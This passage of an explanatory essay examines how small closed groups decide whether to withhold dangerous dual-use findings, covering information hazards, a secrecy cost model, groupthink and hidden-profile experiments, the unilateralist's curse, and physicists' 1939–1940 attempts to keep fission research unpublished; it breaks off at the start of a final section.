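# How small groups decide to keep dangerous findings secret, and where those decisions go wrong

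## What it means to withhold a dangerous finding

When researchers find a result that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, the few people who know of it have to decide how much to tell everyone else. In one such case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two American AI companies, announced on December 5, 2026 that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. They also backed a faster move to newer encryption standards. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. An outsider cannot judge from the announcement alone how serious the weaknesses are or whether the companies chose well.

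Physicists faced a similar choice over nuclear fission in 1939, as did virologists over bird flu in 2011. Security agencies face it whenever they find a flaw in widely used software. The fields differ a good deal, but a few terms and one rough calculation apply to all three.

### Terms

A dual-use finding is a result that could be used for protection or progress, but also for serious harm. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies "dual-use" to knowledge from peaceful, legitimate research that someone could turn to harmful ends. It reserves "dual-use research of concern" for work that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. The framework is about biology, but WHO says its principles hold for other sciences too. The dual-use category is very wide. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018),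 Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out that even an account of how a common medicine works might help someone trying to defeat it, and they doubt that anyone can draw a clear line around the dangerous part of biology. Knowing that a result is dual-use is therefore little help in deciding what to do with it.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) sorts these risks by what causes the harm. In a data hazard, it is specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, and sometimes so is a demonstration that something can be done. In an attention hazard, the facts are already public, and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. Lewis and colleagues recount that Japan took the public repudiation of biological weapons in the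 Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons program.

Removing details from a paper deals only with the data hazard. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods, but anyone who read the announcement still learned that the weaknesses exist and can be found.

The people who know about a finding and decide what to do with it are a closed group if outsiders cannot see their reasons. This depends little on the group's size, so even a committee of thirty is closed if its minutes are sealed. A closed group lacks outside review, which is examination of the finding or the decision by people who neither made it nor answer to those who did.

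### Between publishing and silence

Withholding a dangerous finding means keeping all or part of it unpublished, temporarily or permanently. There are at least six options for handling such a finding, and all of them except full publication involve withholding. People often argue as if the only choice were between openness and secrecy.

- Full publication. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI language models can bring people with limited biology training up to expert level or beyond. The paper classes its own result as an attention hazard and defends publication on the ground that concealment would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold up safeguards.
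- Delay. Computer security has a norm of this kind, which the incubator Nonlinear cites in its digest of writing on information hazards: do not publicize a vulnerability until there is a fix.
- Redaction, or publishing with the dangerous details removed. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how open AI search engines are to manipulation, gives its measurements and holds back the templates and tools that a manipulator could reuse.
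- Managed access, which gives the withheld details only to people who pass a check. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a strict form: trusted academic or government institutions do the sensitive work through a monitored cloud service, with identity checks and detailed logs.
- Telling only a government. Anthropic and OpenAI reported to Washington first and consulted officials closely on what to disclose to the public and when.
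- Silence. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially hazardous result, and never published.

A group can combine these options or move between them as circumstances change. Bostrom adds that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance is also dangerous, and often more so.

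*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing among the options in AI safety work. A committee would decide each restriction. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and an outside expert, though in some cases a company could substitute its own safety team for the outside expert. The members would sign a form covering who could misuse the material, how much harm to expect, what could reduce that harm, how far to restrict release, and a date or condition for reviewing the decision. Any missing item would be enough reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would record that something had been withheld and who signed, and anyone who challenged the decision would get a second committee with at least half its members new.

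Navaie's scheme doesn't allow complete secrecy, since even when researchers delay release, they must publish that they are restricting the finding and why. That seems right when the danger lies in the details, but if the idea itself is dangerous, the notice could give it away. Bostrom also warned that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden information is worth having.

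Actual practice is much looser. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such research, and that journals screen manuscripts voluntarily and unevenly. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make an organism more dangerous by giving it new or stronger abilities). According to ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, it replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern. On publication, the new policy says only that journals "should consider" setting up review procedures. In most fields, then, whoever holds the finding decides whether to withhold it.

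### The basic calculation

Withholding gains the misuse it averts each year and loses what defenders and scientists would have done with the finding each year, for as long as the secret lasts. If B is the misuse averted per year, D the value lost per year and T the number of years, then

net gain = (B − D) × T.

To use invented numbers, if B is 10 and D is 6, secrecy gains 4 a year. But if the group has underestimated the work outsiders would do, and D is really 12, secrecy loses 2 a year while the group still believes it gains 4. That underestimate makes the decision wrong even if the group judged the finding's danger perfectly.

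The formula treats the secret as airtight until the group ends it. In fact someone else may find the same thing. Call the rediscovery rate r, the yearly chance that another party independently finds what the group is withholding. If r stays constant, the chance that nobody else has found it after t years is

e^(−rt).

As with radioactive decay, the secret has a small, fixed chance of ending in each short stretch of time, and the chances of surviving each stretch multiply. At r = 0.2, the probability that the finding is still unique is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, after three years and about 14% after ten.

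The effect of rediscovery on the sum depends on who rediscovers the finding. If the second finder publishes, both the gain and the loss from withholding stop. If the second finder is an attacker who keeps quiet, the gain stops but the loss continues, because defenders still don't know about the finding. The table shows the attacker case with B = 10, D = 6 and r = 0.2, counting averted misuse only for as long as no attacker has the finding.

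| Years kept secret | Expected misuse averted | Value lost to defenders and science | Net | Net if nobody rediscovers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 6 | +3.1 | +4 |
| 2.5 | 19.7 | 15 | +4.7 | +10 |
| 5 | 31.6 | 30 | +1.6 | +20 |
| 10 | 43.2 | 60 | −16.8 | +40 |

The best time to publish in this example is after about two and a half years, when the expected gain per year has fallen to 6 and no longer covers the loss. A group that ignores rediscovery would calculate a steady net gain from withholding and see no reason to ever publish.

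This sketch uses a single r for all adversaries, but Lewis and colleagues think the differences between adversaries should change the decision. If the likely misusers are a few highly capable states, they probably have an easy finding already or soon will, and sharing it mostly helps defenders. If they are many and unskilled, most of them may never make even an easy finding on their own, so publishing it can be risky.

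### What a closed group is badly placed to know

The group usually understands the technical side of B, meaning what the finding makes possible, better than anyone. But it may know much less about who would act on it, since virologists and mathematicians have no special insight into that. The same biological information can be dangerous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a terrorist has it but lacks the money, equipment or practical skill to use it. The group's limited knowledge of who might use the finding is one of the better arguments for telling a government.

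D is harder to estimate, because much of the value of publication depends on what people who have not seen the finding would do with it, and the group cannot ask them without showing it to them. The group may also base its estimate on the wrong field. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers had done this by applying conclusions from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favors the defense. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether an adequate defense is possible, and nobody can assume that it is for AI research.

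Whether a closed group overrates or underrates D probably depends on what its members get rewarded for. Academics have reasons to overrate it, since universities seldom grant tenure for papers that a researcher chose not to publish, and Bostrom expects scholars to be biased in favor of their own field. People whose standing rests on access to secrets have an incentive to underrate it.

r depends on other people's unpublished work, which may be as secret as the group's own. Software security is one of the few fields in which researchers have tried to measure it. The cryptography announcement hints that r can be high, since two competing companies testing similar systems both found weaknesses within a short period. They did not say whether these were the same weaknesses, but they warned that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Nonlinear's digest cautions that people who know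 a thing tend to assume it is widely known, which would lead them to overestimate r.

The group only partly controls even T. If several groups hold the finding, the one most inclined to publish decides for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Finally, the finding may be wrong, or less dangerous than it looks. Somebody would probably notice such an error in open science, but it may persist under secrecy because the people who could spot it cannot see the finding or the reasoning.

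### Four kinds of error

A group can withhold a finding it should have published. Secrecy can slow the response to an emergency, and well-meaning people who haven't been warned may come upon the same danger by accident. The opposite error is harder to undo, because revealing a secret is far easier than making a published fact secret again. This is a fair reason to withhold a finding at first when in doubt, but a weaker reason to withhold it permanently, because the harm from secrecy keeps accumulating.

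It can be hard to say which of these two errors a group has made, or whether it has made either. In 2001 Australian researchers working on the control of mouse populations published their finding that an altered mousepox virus had killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and the worry was that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another team might make a similar change without thinking of the danger. Critics held that the paper could only put society at risk. Some experts thought it had helped by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and by prompting work on drugs. In 2018 Lewis and colleagues gave more weight to the hazard, arguing that because the worst case was a threat to civilization, the arguments for disclosure might have to be stronger. These people disagreed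 about B and D in the calculation, and nobody had measured either.

The third error is keeping a finding secret after the reason for secrecy has gone. Attackers may have discovered it themselves, a defense may now exist, or the danger may have turned out to be small. An essay that Nonlinear summarizes plausibly explains the error by noting that the benefits of secrecy are easy to see while the harms build up slowly and out of sight, so continuing always looks justified. Status may also play a part. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders. Navaie's compulsory re-evaluation date is aimed at this error, and it probably takes the least effort of any safeguard in the scheme.

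Finally, a group may be right to keep a secret but still handle it badly. Lewis and colleagues single out late attempts at secrecy, where a loud dispute over whether to release something draws attention to it and reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear. Partial disclosure can also cause problems. In *The world is not ending*, written for the news site Axios, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had rattled markets by the time the companies and the US government issued their statements. This is not evidence that the companies should have published their methods.

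### The secrets nobody hears about

Past cases are a biased sample, because secrets that leak or cause a scandal enter the record, while those that are kept successfully may never become known. A passage in Nonlinear's digest makes the same point about censorship that backfires: "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator."

The distortion can be large. Suppose that closed groups kept 100 dangerous findings secret, and that 80 of these decisions worked out well and 20 badly. If half of the bad decisions become public but only one in twenty of the good ones, historians will know of 14 cases, 10 of them failures, and will see a failure rate of 71% when the true rate is 20%. These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows the real ones.

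There is some bias in the other direction. When a group needlessly withholds a useful result, a vaccine or a repair may never be made, and this leaves no trace either. The researchers who are said to have thrown out their virus stocks may have prevented a disaster or destroyed the first clue to a treatment, and without a published result nobody can tell which.

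## How small closed groups misjudge: experiments and models

Experiments avoid the selection bias of the historical record. The experimenter sets the right answer in advance, controls who knows what, and counts every group, including the ones that do well. But nearly all the participants have been students working on invented problems, which limits how much we can infer about experts facing a real hazard.

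### Groupthink

The best-known theory of bad group decisions is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. Groupthink is a cohesive group's drive to agree, even when this keeps it from testing its judgement. Janis based the theory on four American disasters: the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared these with two successful decisions, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis (Esser 1998, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*). He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered the best example.

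*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lays out Janis's theory of groupthink as a causal chain. It starts with cohesion, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. The risk grows if the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favored option, it has no methodical procedure, or its members share a background and ideology. Stress from an outside threat, a recent failure or a choice in which every option looks morally wrong adds to the risk. The group then shows up to eight symptoms. It feels invulnerable and morally right, explains away warnings and stereotypes its opponents. Members press dissenters to conform, keep their own doubts quiet and believe that everyone agrees. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few options, barely consults experts and makes no plan for failure.

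A group deciding in secret about a dangerous finding starts with several of these causes. It is insulated by definition and probably under stress, and its members may all come from one laboratory or company.

Janis also proposed remedies, and a closed group can adopt most of them. The leader can withhold an opinion and ask for objections. The group can split up from time to time and hold a "second-chance" meeting after reaching a preliminary agreement. But Janis also recommended that members consult trusted associates and that outside experts challenge the group. Secrecy hinders these two remedies, the ones that would bring in new information.

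### What is left of the theory

Groupthink became famous long before researchers had tested it much. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of it in 25 years.

Janis's original cases are weak evidence because he mostly began with fiascoes and then looked for what had gone wrong within the group. Aldag and Fuller note that people who know a decision turned out badly tend to infer that the process was bad too. They also describe a 1989 reanalysis by Clark McCauley, who found that all eight decisions he examined, good and bad, came from cohesive groups facing an outside threat, so neither cohesion nor threat could explain why some of them failed.

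Philip Tetlock and colleagues did a more rigorous test in 1992, which Esser describes. They used books and articles about ten historical cases to rate how each group had behaved, then compared each profile with ideal types of groupthink and careful decision-making. The ratings matched Janis's classifications of all seven of his cases. They also suggested that faults in a group's structure and procedures lead to groupthink, but did not support cohesion or stress as causes. This is better evidence than Janis had, though the historians who wrote those books, like Janis, knew how each case had turned out.

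Laboratory experiments give less support to the theory of groupthink. Cohesion has had little consistent effect, and in some experiments members of close-knit groups censored themselves less than members of loose ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The best-supported cause is a directive leader. Groups with such leaders generally propose fewer solutions and mention fewer facts, although Aldag and Fuller caution that this is close to true by definition, because a leader who shuts down discussion will get less of it. Few experiments have produced the bad decisions that the theory is meant to explain. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues produced them in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* by giving groups labels to make them feel like a unit and threatening their self-esteem with a warning that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Groups given both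 the label and the warning decided badly, but according to Esser, so did groups given neither.

Later evidence also gives little support to Janis's theory of groupthink. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in 2000 and found that two held, while seven had significant results in the opposite direction.

Insulation is the most important of the proposed causes for closed groups, but only one of the laboratory studies in Esser's review examined it. Moorhead and Montanari found that insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis would have expected. Contrary to his expectations, the teams also felt less invulnerable and consulted experts more. In McCauley's reading of the historical cases, however, insulation was among the better predictors, along with a leader who promotes an option and members who are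 too alike.

Accountability may also matter, although it was not on Janis's list. Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld found in 1991 that groups whose members expected to answer for their decision had more trouble agreeing, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women. The evidence is thin, but it is relevant to groups whose reasons outsiders will not see.

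There is better evidence for worrying about leaders who announce their preference early and groups that lack a proper procedure than about members who like each other too much. The popular version of groupthink, which blames disastrous decisions on that closeness, has little support.

### Facts that never come up

A group can also go wrong without any pressure to agree. In a problem called a hidden profile, members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave such a problem to students at Miami University in Ohio, who met in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president.

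Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral, so A was the best choice. In some groups every member read all the facts, while in others each member read only ten per candidate. In one version of the ten-fact condition, each of the four members learned all of A's bad points but only two of A's good ones, a different two for each person. Each also learned all of B's good points but only one of the bad. In a second version, half of each group got material that favored B and half got material that favored C. In both versions the four members together held every fact, and the experimenters had warned them that their information might differ.

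With full information, 83% of 18 groups chose A. With divided information, 18% of 38 groups did.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons why discussion did not undo the effect of dividing the information among members. The first is probability. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know (the number is invented). A fact that all four know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Second, people tend to recall and argue from facts that favor the candidate they already prefer. After the discussion, members of the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, though most of them had read those points at the start.

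The groups behaved much as if they had counted opinions. Of the 25 groups in which three members began with the same favorite, 24 chose it. Each of the seven divided groups that found A had, by chance, started with at least two members who liked it.

Many other experiments followed, and Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 of them in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than with full information. Bigger groups talked for longer but spent a larger share of the talk on facts that everyone already knew.

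### When the missing fact is outside the room

In all these experiments the group could have solved the problem, because its members together had all the facts they needed. A closed group may be missing some of them. The table shows what would happen if some of the four members were shut out of the first divided version of the Stasser and Titus experiment. It counts good points minus bad points for A and B, on the generous assumption that everyone present shares everything they have read.

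| Members in the room | Candidate A | Candidate B | Better on the facts in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +3 | B |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | B |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | A |
| 4 | +4 | 0 | A |

When two members are left out, the other two pick the wrong candidate even if they communicate perfectly. No rule for running the meeting would help them, and they cannot tell from inside the group that anything is missing.

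With a dangerous finding, the absent people might include a vaccine developer who could use the data, or an engineer who knows that attackers have already found the flaw. The group's own information is also likely to be lopsided, as B's was, because everyone in the room has studied the danger, while the benefits would go to many people outside it. That would bias the group toward secrecy. In a group of researchers who all want to publish, the missing person might be someone who knows about a likely attacker, and the bias would be toward publication.

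### Why discussion makes people surer

Group polarization is the tendency of a group that leans one way to lean further that way after talking. The student elections show something like it. In the groups with full information, 67% of members preferred A before the discussion and 85% afterwards. In the first divided version, 61% preferred B before and 75% afterwards. Discussion strengthened the majority's view about equally whether that view was right or wrong. (Stasser and Titus measured how many people held each preference, not how strongly, so this is only part of what psychologists mean by polarization.)

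An older explanation, from Burnstein and Vinokur, is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favor, which would be a good reason to become more confident. But B's supporters had all read the same good points about B, so they can't have learned much in B's favor from each other. If a committee goes into a meeting inclined to withhold a finding and comes out determined to, its greater certainty may not reflect any new evidence.

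Disagreement at the start sometimes helps. Stasser and Titus expected groups split between B and C to argue more and so discover A, but only 12% of them chose A, against 24% of the groups that mostly favored B, a difference too small to mean much. Disagreement did help in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, in which Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand did better than groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference, which did poorly.

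An easy way to get disagreement is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group's preference. This can work better than free discussion, though it causes some bad feeling. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared appointed advocates with people who sincerely disagreed, and found that the sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas. One plausible reason is that people who know an advocate is playing a part don't have to wonder whether the advocate might be right. Closed groups will often have few sincere dissenters, because members tend to admit people they trust and can easily justify leaving out someone known to have disagreed about secrecy.

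### Students and experts

It is unclear how much of this carries over to experts with a real hazard. Aldag and Fuller found that every groupthink experiment up to 1993 had used students and hypothetical or simulated decisions, and never military strategists, managers or politicians. Strangers who meet for an hour have no shared history, office politics or careers at stake.

Some of the differences favor the experts. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups try to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when crucial clues were divided among the members. The groups with acquaintances were more inclined to pool information, whereas strangers tended to add up their opinions. A team that has worked together for years may therefore do better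 on a hidden profile than the students did. Experts can also take weeks over a decision, look things up and come back to it.

Other differences make the experts' task harder. Between them, the students had every relevant fact, and their problem had a right answer. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* notes that laboratory groups have generally had more information than real-life groups. People who decide about a dangerous finding may never learn whether they were right, so they have few chances to learn from mistakes. Their leader may also control their jobs, a condition that experimenters can't reproduce with undergraduates.

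The basic failure to bring up unshared facts probably carries over from the experiments to real decisions about secrecy, because it depends on little more than which members know which facts. The percentages measured in the experiments almost certainly don't apply to those decisions.

### The unilateralist's curse

Everyone in these experiments had to agree on one choice, but when several people or laboratories know of a dangerous finding, any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that publication will then happen too often, even if all of them care only about the common good. The person who publishes is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the value of publishing, much as the highest bidder in an auction is likely to have overestimated what the item is worth (the "winner's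 curse").

An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, has a model with five agents. Suppose that publication is truly worth −1, so that it does net harm. Each of the five judges estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and favors publication if the estimate comes out above zero. A judge gets this wrong only if the error is greater than +1, which has probability

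p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If any judge can publish alone, the finding stays secret only if all five get it right, so the probability of publication is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 0.58.

If publication takes a majority, at least three of the five have to make the same mistake:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.03.

The same five people with the same judgement publish a harmful finding 58% of the time under one rule and 3% under the other.

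If publication is instead worth +1 and any one member can veto it, the finding comes out only if nobody underestimates that value by more than 1, so the group wrongly withholds it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem and compare it to a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it.

| Rule for five independent judges | Publishes when it should not (value −1) | Withholds when it should not (value +1) |
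|---|---|---|
| One judge decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Any one can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five must agree to publish | 0.3% | 18% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Since publication is harder to undo than secrecy, a group might reasonably accept wrongly withholding more findings in order to wrongly publish fewer. Requiring four votes out of five to publish does this while wrongly withholding far fewer findings than a rule that gives every member a veto. People who worry about the unilateralist's curse usually have leaks in mind, but a committee in which any one member can block publication keeps too much secret, and those mistakes are harder to notice.

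Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The judges can share their data and reasoning, although if the information is hazardous, sharing it may be the disclosure they disagree about. Each judge can also set a threshold above zero for the estimated value of acting, because a judge whose action makes the difference is probably the most optimistic. In one version of the model, where the true value is as uncertain as each judge's error, the best threshold is 0.54 with two judges and 1 with four. Or the judges can agree to follow a decision rule. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, but a majority vote, which the US biosecurity board used for the bird flu papers, also averages out some of the individual errors.

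The model doesn't show that people who break ranks are usually wrong. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problem mostly affects people who fail to allow for their own fallibility. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action on its record and notes that Bostrom and his two co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. One of their examples is the *Progressive*, a magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was shielding policy from public scrutiny. In 2013 Bostrom and his co-authors still thought it was perhaps too soon to call the publication a mistake.

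### When everyone makes the same mistake

The majority's 3% error rate depends on the judges erring independently. If all five share the same error, they all vote the same way, and the majority is wrong 16% of the time, as often as a single judge. Every rule in the table then gives 16% in both columns, so it no longer matters who has a veto.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All of them know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each therefore knows more evidence against the suspect than for him, and they vote unanimously for guilt, even though the group as a whole has three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

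Members of a closed group have often had the same briefing from the same people. They may also defer to one respected colleague, as some biosecurity researchers do on what is safe to discuss, and so repeat that colleague's errors. Usually, the members' errors are partly shared and partly independent. If half the variance of each judge's error is common to all five, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind helps only a little, because the error rate never falls below about 8%, however many join.

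## Nuclear fission, 1939–1940: physicists agree to stay silent

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus in two. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If each fission also released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

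Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he proposed in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought a chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the kinds Szilard was then considering.

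### The first attempt

Szilard was in New York, without a job, when he heard about fission in January 1939. He wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research quiet. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means we may die. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility while he took it to mean assuming the worst.

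On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons. The letter was weak because Szilard said he was writing only to explain a cable he might send. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about other things and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed the idea had been dropped. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

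Two teams at Columbia, Szilard's and Fermi's, had also just found that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority and arranged for the journal to delay them. Then they heard about the French report, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible, and that Joliot-Curie would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans could read his results and he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

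While Pegram was deciding, Szilard's friends recruited other laboratories. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf cabled Hans Halban, a friend in the Paris group, proposing that physicists still send papers to the journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support from Britain. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep the results from military experts. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* also joined.

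Only the Paris group had yet to agree. Weart reconstructs its reasons for refusing from the members' later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues expected nuclear power long before any bomb. They pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare isotope uranium-235, which fissions most easily. If they kept quiet and others published, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, which as far as they knew was the idea of two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

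Science Service, an American news agency, made agreement harder by mistakenly describing the French result as a confirmation of Carnegie Institution work it had reported on February 24. The Carnegie group had seen only a few delayed neutrons from fission fragments, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French cabled that the proposal to stay silent was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard corrected the error the next day, and Joliot-Curie replied that he favored publishing.

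Pegram then released the Columbia papers. Weart says Pegram thought secrecy was hopeless after the French published and refused to stay silent. Szilard instead remembered the reason as Rabi's discovery that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, which led Rabi to conclude that word had spread. But Goldhaber knew because Szilard had told him in confidence.

The agreement of the British, the Danes and the other Americans achieved little without the French, because any laboratory able to do the experiment could end the secrecy alone. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. The French seem to have underestimated the danger, but so did Fermi and Bohr, who still went along with the plan. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, also records that leading American and British physicists agreed and that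 Joliot-Curie refused.

On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this paper with prompting George Thomson to warn the British government, and three German scientists to write to theirs. But Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, date the expert meeting that followed one of the German letters to April 24, only two days later, so the French report in March may have mattered more in Germany. Full agreement to stay silent would probably have gained some time, but perhaps not much. Weart counts only two groups in the world doing this kind of experiment, and they had reached the same answer within weeks of each other.

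### The second attempt

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it yet. He also used the paper to pressure the government. Albert Einstein wrote a letter, which was forwarded to President Roosevelt, warning that the paper would be published unless someone delayed it. At a meeting in April an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and the government would take no action.

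A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. The two practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen and was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it low enough to make graphite look very promising. Szilard suggested keeping the measurement private. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram, who had changed his mind since 1939, asked Fermi not to publish it.

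In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he pointed out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself fission. Weart calls the paper a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publishing it, partly by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, though there was none yet.

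Neither man had heard about the letter that Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published in the *Physical Review* on June 15, so neither could stop it. McMillan and Abelson had made element 93, the step before plutonium, but had not seen what it had to do with fission. Popp and de Klerk report that the issue reached Berlin by July or August. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had been considering element 93 as an explosive there, and German scientists learned from the letter that element 94, plutonium, was the better choice.

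Protests from as far away as Britain helped a scheme that Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just started. Breit had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and arranged to become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Authors could expect their papers to be published eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission without government involvement.

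The war was probably the main reason this attempt held when the 1939 plan had not. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. The French, British and Germans had already gone quiet, so an American who withheld a paper no longer risked seeing Joliot-Curie publish it first. Going through the editors also helped, because they could hold back papers from physicists like McMillan and Abelson, who did not know they had anything to hide. A request from a member of the Academy also carried more weight than one from Szilard. The promise of credit can't explain the difference, because the 1939 plan had protected priority too.

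Fermi later said that secrecy "was not started by generals" but by physicists, mostly by Szilard (quoted in Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). The Atomic Energy Act wrote nuclear secrecy into law only after the war.

Secrecy soon worked against the people who had asked for it. Szilard recalled that the chairman of the government's uranium committee once thought Szilard and Fermi should be kept out of a meeting on their own work because it was secret.

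### Did the silence mislead the Germans?

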